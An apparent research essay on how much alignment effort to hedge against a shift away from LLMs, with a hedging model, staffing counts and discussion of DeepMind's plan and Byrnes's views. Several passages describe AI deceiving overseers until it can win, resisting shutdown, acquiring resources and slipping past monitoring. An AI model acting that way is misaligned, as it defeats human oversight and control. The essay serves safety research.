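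In his 2016 essay on prosaic AGI, Christiano argued that AGI built from known methods should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. He claimed only that the chance of such an AGI was above 10%, so his argument needed reasons besides probability.

One reason was that waiting wouldn't help much. The alignment proposals of the time hardly depended on details such as a network's architecture, and developers of a prosaic AGI would, by definition, learn nothing fundamentally new about intelligence while building it. Having the finished system might make researchers several times more efficient, but Christiano didn't expect it to lead them to a solution if they had no idea how to find one before.

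He also put a limit on the value of knowing the details in advance. Suppose that each possible approach to AGI needs completely different alignment work, and that the likeliest approach has probability $p$. The first unit of work is worth $V$ if it addresses the right approach and nothing otherwise. A researcher who doesn't know which approach will win works on the likeliest and can expect $pV$, while one who knows gets $V$. Foreknowledge therefore multiplies the value of the work by

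$$\frac{V}{pV} = \frac{1}{p}.$$

If the present paradigm has a 55–85% chance of producing the first AGI, knowing in advance whether it will do so would multiply the value of the first unit of research by 1.2 to 1.8 at most, since work on the wrong approach is usually worth something. A gain of this size is a weak reason to wait, but the reason would be much stronger if there were ten equally likely approaches.

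A commenter objected that the limit should depend on the least likely approach. If a field gives 30% of its effort to the approach that wins, it could have given more than three times as much if it had known the winner in advance. Christiano answered that he meant the expected value of the first unit of work, and agreed that a whole field would spread its effort. So his limit shows how little one researcher loses by starting early, but not how a field should divide its people.

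His argument about timing has more bearing on that. He guessed that an hour of alignment work is about ten times as important if AGI arrives within 15 years than if it arrives later, because of diminishing returns. An early AGI is also more likely to use known methods. Suppose someone in 2016 gave AGI from known methods a 20% chance, all of it within 15 years, and expected any other kind to come later. Known methods would then deserve a weight of

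$$\frac{0.2 \times 10}{0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 1} = 71\%.$$

The same correction matters now. In the earlier example, about two-thirds of the 28% chance of a shift came from AGI arriving around 2050. If we give work ten times as much weight when AGI arrives on one of the two earlier dates (2028 and 2033), the weight on a shift falls to about 15%. The factor of ten is only a guess, but giving late arrival less weight seems right.

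Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that nobody could align prosaic AGI and that the only safe route was to understand intelligence much better first. Christiano replied that it is very hard to be confident that a problem has no solution. He added that if this problem has none, researchers should find that out early, because preventing a catastrophe would then depend on persuading developers to hold back.

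### A simple model of the split

A small illustrative model shows how the probability of a shift and the transfer rate combine. Its inputs are rough judgements.

Let $a$ be the weight on no shift and $1-a$ the weight on a shift. Researchers spend a share $x$ of their effort on present systems and the rest, the hedge, on whatever would replace them. If there is no shift, only the first share counts. If there is one, the hedge counts in full and work on present systems counts at the transfer rate $r$. Assume that returns are logarithmic, so that doubling the relevant work always adds the same value. The expected value is then

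$$a\ln x + (1-a)\ln\big(1-x+rx\big).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{a}{x} = \frac{(1-a)(1-r)}{1-(1-r)x}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{a}{1-r},$$

with a maximum of 1. The table gives the hedge, $1-x$, for different inputs.

| Weight on a shift | Nothing transfers | 10% transfers | 20% transfers | 40% transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 6% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 30% | 22% | 12.5% | 0 |
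| 45% | 45% | 39% | 31% | 8% |

The hedge falls to zero once the transfer rate is at least as high as the weight on a shift. With a 30% weight, this happens at a transfer rate of 30%, because ordinary work on LLMs then provides enough preparation. The earlier estimates of the direct transfer rate were 10–40% for a move to brain-like AGI and 40–70% for something like JEPA. On those figures, special preparation is worthwhile in the model mainly for the brain-like case.

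Timing matters just as much. If nothing transfers, and the shift would come so late that preparing for it is only a tenth as valuable, the weights become 0.7 and 0.03. The hedge then falls from 30% to about 4% (0.03/0.73).

Researchers also have to guess which shift to prepare for. Suppose the 30% is split equally among three possible shifts that each need different work. Each then has a weight of only 10%, and under the model, the best plan includes no special work on any of them once the transfer rate reaches 10%.

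In this model, the exact split matters little unless hardly anything transfers. With a 30% weight on a shift and a transfer rate of 20%, moving from no hedge to the best hedge is worth as much as having 3% more researchers. At a transfer rate of 10%, it is worth as much as having 17% more. This conclusion depends on the model's use of a logarithm, which makes having no relevant work infinitely bad. For the same reason, when the transfer rate is zero, the best hedge is always greater than zero, however unlikely the shift.

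### What the model leaves out

The model makes researchers choose once, but in reality they can switch when a new method starts to win. Suppose that today's researchers do one unit of work in total, and that later researchers will do $B$ units on the new method after they recognise it. If nothing transfers, the best hedge today becomes

$$1 - a(1+B),$$

which reaches zero at $B = 0.43$ when $a = 0.7$. So if the people who come later can do even half as much as today's researchers, the model says to leave the shift to them. They would also know what they were working on.

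But some research takes years no matter how many people work on it. Learning from human preferences took about five years to get from simulated backflips to chatbots. If a problem needs eight years of sequential work, and the new method gives two years of warning, somebody has to do the first six years of work before the warning comes. For such problems $B$ is close to zero, and the argument for hedging applies again. Slow problems are therefore the best candidates for early work, since a problem that a hundred people could solve in six months can wait.

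Later researchers may also be AI systems. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan, describes "bootstrapping", in which each generation of aligned AI helps to align the next and does it better than people would. This would add indirect transfer to the direct kind, and in the model, raising $r$ from 20% to 30% is enough to eliminate the 12.5% hedge.

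The paper notes, however, that bootstrapping needs a model that really tries to align its successor, and measures that only stop a misaligned model from doing severe harm don't provide such a model. If developers have only those measures when the new method arrives, they can't count on AI to make up for the missing years.

### How researchers divide their effort now

A count in September 2025 found about 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety, at roughly 70 organisations. The largest categories were LLM safety, interpretability and a miscellaneous group that mostly did other experimental work. Only about 14 people at the active organisations, or about 2%, worked in categories that clearly don't depend on LLMs: eight in agent foundations, four in other theory, one in provably safe AI and one (Byrnes) in brain-like AGI.

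The count is rough because its compiler estimated staff numbers from websites. A researcher at one academic centre said it understated the size of his group by nearly half. It also missed people who do safety work at organisations that aren't labelled as safety organisations.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* sorts the field by research programme. It loosely estimates that more than 500 people, mostly in AI companies, work on improving existing models by adjusting their outputs. It also estimates that one to five people work on brain-like AGI safety, and another one to ten on how to infer an AI's goals without assuming that it runs on today's kind of computation. Adding the other theoretical programmes that have an estimate brings the total to between 15 and 80 people. On either count, the share that would qualify as a hedge is probably between 2% and 10%.

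Funding is harder to break down by approach, because AI companies pay for most of the safety work on their own models and don't publish what it costs. Arb Research estimated that safety teams make up under 5% of staff even at the highest-ranked of five AI companies, and under 1% at the lowest-ranked. Research on brain-like AGI safety depends mainly on one philanthropic funder, the Astera Institute.

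A very small hedge also makes it harder to switch later. Suppose the field suddenly needed 180 people, or 30% of the 600, on a new kind of AI. If the number working on it doubled every year, reaching 180 would take nearly four years from 14, but about 19 months from 60. LLM researchers could switch faster than that, but they would need somebody to learn from. People also seem to be available, since organisers expected safety fellowships to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026.

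A reasonable target is perhaps 5–15% of technical alignment work. The table would permit anything from nothing to 45%, so this range depends as much on judgement about what the table omits as on its results. The chance to switch later and the prospect of help from AI are reasons to keep the share low, but some problems take long enough to solve that it shouldn't be zero. The field should probably do more if the actual current share is near 2%. A share near 10% would already be about right, and the remaining question would be whether those researchers are working on the slowest problems.

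### DeepMind's assumption that the paradigm continues

Shah and colleagues are among the few to say openly that their plans assume the current paradigm will remain the main way of improving AI for the foreseeable future. They look in detail at the years to 2030.

They argue that computing power, data and algorithmic efficiency drove past progress, can plausibly keep growing at about their past rates, and should keep producing better systems. They also argue that any rival approach would start far behind in expertise and capital and would struggle to attract investment while LLMs kept improving, and that no rival has so far shown close to the same promise.

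The second set is a version of the eliminative argument, but Shah and colleagues use it where it works best. They are predicting which method will lead over about five years, and a head start in money and skill is good evidence about that. But so little money goes into rival methods that the lack of a known promising one is weak evidence that none exists.

The plan follows from the assumption. Because powerful AI might arrive by 2030, the plan is an "anytime" approach of measures that developers could quickly add to the current way of building models. It defers work on more speculative risks until there is better evidence, since a safeguard is much easier to design once one knows how the dangerous ability arises. Deferring this work relies on another assumption, that abilities won't jump suddenly when computing power and research effort grow gradually. A new method could cause a sudden jump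 even if LLMs never did.

DeepMind acknowledges that if the present paradigm stalls, much of its research will lose its relevance, but so will much of the danger. If a new paradigm takes over instead, many of its plans will no longer be appropriate and it will have to rethink its approach fundamentally. Failing to foresee a new paradigm would thus do the most damage, yet the plan does the least to address it.

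However, their definition of the paradigm is very broad. It covers scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to turn them into abilities, and finding more efficient algorithms. JEPA would fit it, and brain-like AGI arguably would too. Yet parts of the plan depend on narrower features of today's models. The plan doesn't directly address "goal drift", in which a system's goals change as it learns new concepts during use, because LLMs learned too weakly from their context for this to seem like a near-term problem. It also puts off addressing the risks of systems that edit their own weights.

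These exclusions looked sensible in April 2025, but *From AGI to ASI*, which shares several of the plan's authors, describes researchers as working frantically to add continual learning and other missing ingredients. A system that keeps learning after release would still belong to the paradigm as DeepMind defines it, and could still have the problem the plan sets aside. Planners would do better to list the features each safeguard needs, such as fixed weights or readable reasoning, and watch for the loss of any of them.

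### Planning ahead or reacting

Dileep George, a DeepMind researcher who works on brain-inspired AI, thinks people will notice problems with AGI as it develops and adapt to them. He also doubts that LLMs will lead to AGI. He has compared them to airships and people like himself to the Wright brothers, whose airplanes at first performed far worse than airships. Byrnes shares his doubts about LLMs, but argued in a reply that this is why adapting to problems as they appear won't be enough.

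Byrnes's main point is that while a new algorithm still does worse than LLMs, hardly anyone outside the field will care about it, and politicians certainly won't. By the time it causes problems that everyone can see, most of the scientific work will be over. He thinks there might then be a couple of years before such a system could permanently escape human control, or no time at all.

He gives several reasons for expecting it to be short:

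- As Alexander also argues, developers could quickly turn their existing chips to a new algorithm.
- A human-like learning algorithm wouldn't need 20 years to grow up. It could read and practise faster than a person and combine what many copies learned, so Byrnes guesses months.
- An AI that wanted power would have reason to behave well until it could win, so growing danger might not show up as a series of growing incidents.

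The problem might take a long time to solve even with working systems to experiment on. Byrnes notes that doctors have plenty of cancer patients to study, and cancer is still hard to cure.

He therefore wants researchers to work out how to give a brain-like AGI good motives before anyone works out how its learning algorithm operates. He thinks this order is possible because the brain's steering subsystem is largely separate from its learning subsystem, so scientists can study social instincts without discovering how to build a powerful learner. The order matters because research on a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet can help people build it sooner. Preparing for any change of approach may do more harm than good if it speeds up that change, and the model does not account for this.

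Byrnes explicitly restricts his argument to a future in which people, not LLMs, invent the new method. If LLMs invent it instead, as in Demski's fallback position, early human work on brain-like AGI would matter less. Byrnes says many alignment researchers give the human-led route more than a 10% chance, which he considers high enough to justify thinking it through, even if it isn't the most likely route. That seems to justify having dozens of people work on the problem instead of one, but it wouldn't justify moving a third of the field to it.

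Between planning everything now and waiting to react, there is the option of deciding in advance what would change the plan. Sarma and colleagues recommend this for AGI policy in general. They want explicit triggers for reassessment, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself, or the automation of more than half of AI research. Their triggers concern how soon AGI will come. Alignment researchers could set similar ones for a change of method:

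- A rival's loss keeps falling faster than a transformer's as its computing budget grows.
- A leading company releases a model that keeps changing its weights in use.
- A leading company moves a substantial share of its research computing to something other than LLMs.

Outsiders might learn about the last of these late, if at all, because companies keep such decisions secret. Triggers would work better if companies agreed to report them to a government body or an evaluator such as METR.

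### Work that would help under any method

If nobody can tell which change of approach to prepare for, research that applies to any of them looks attractive. *From AGI to ASI* calls for such research, asking for advances in "paradigm agnostic fundamental understanding" of AGI, superintelligence and their limits. It also asks how much researchers can infer about what a new paradigm would look like from the features today's systems lack.

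The paper's main example is a theory of universal AI built around AIXI, an imaginary agent that considers every computable explanation of what it observes, favours the simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, so it serves as an upper limit on the intelligence of any machine, whatever it is made of. The paper acknowledges that such limits may matter little in practice. For instance, no machine can work out perfect chess by exhaustive search, but a program can beat every human.

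Some general results are more directly useful for safety. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, so researchers can expect these tendencies in both LLM agents and brain-like learners. Theorists have also described agents that would accept interruption. Theory of this kind has usually been hard to apply, and *From AGI to ASI* says that turning these results into practical guarantees for the largest systems remains an open challenge.

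The model can say how good general work has to be. Suppose an hour of it is worth a fraction $g$ of an hour of specialised work, whichever method wins. When everyone works on present systems, another hour on them adds $a + (1-a) = 1$, because their work is worth less after a shift but there is also less of it, which makes the next hour count for more. An hour of general work adds $ag + (1-a)g/r$. General work is therefore the better choice if

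$$g > \frac{1}{a+(1-a)/r}.$$

With $a = 0.7$ and $r = 0.2$, it needs to be only 45% as productive as work on LLMs, or 69% with $r = 0.4$. Agent foundations probably didn't reach either figure for LLMs, since developers have used so little of its mathematics.

Security measures would probably carry over better to a new approach. In the second half of its plan, DeepMind treats an AI system as a possibly hostile insider, limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does. Restricting an agent's access to passwords, money or laboratory equipment works the same way whether or not the agent is a transformer, as do careful logging and a reliable way to shut the system down. Developers can build these measures now, test them on LLMs and benefit from them immediately, so preparing for a shift takes almost no extra work. The measures would be weaker against a system that learned quickly enough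 to find holes its overseers had missed, and monitoring tools may need retraining for each new kind of AI.

Better defences in the outside world also don't depend on the method. Shah and colleagues give the example of using AI to patch software in critical infrastructure before attackers can exploit it. Tests for dangerous capabilities, like other behavioural tests, largely carry over too.

Rules based on training compute may not work for a new approach. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations to train it. This works reasonably well for LLMs, whose abilities grow with training compute. But if a new method needed a thousandth of the compute, a system that would have taken $10^{27}$ operations would take $10^{24}$ and fall below the threshold. Ordinary progress has the same effect more slowly.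 When algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a given ability needs a tenth of the compute after about two years.

The European Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, but it has to know that the model exists, which may be hard if the new method needs little computing power. Byrnes guesses that a gaming graphics card could run a human-level brain-like AGI, though he stresses that nobody knows, and that learning from less data doesn't guarantee using less computing power. If his guess is right, safeguards that depend on a few large developers would also fail, including DeepMind's plan for keeping dangerous abilities away from criminals.

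A system that never stops learning is also a problem for compute thresholds, because its training compute keeps growing after release. It could be below the threshold when its developer tests it and above the threshold a year later, with different abilities. Regulators could tie duties to what a system can do and require new tests at intervals. Tests take more work than counting operations and can miss things, so compute thresholds are still useful as an easy first filter for LLMs, as long as they aren't the only filter.
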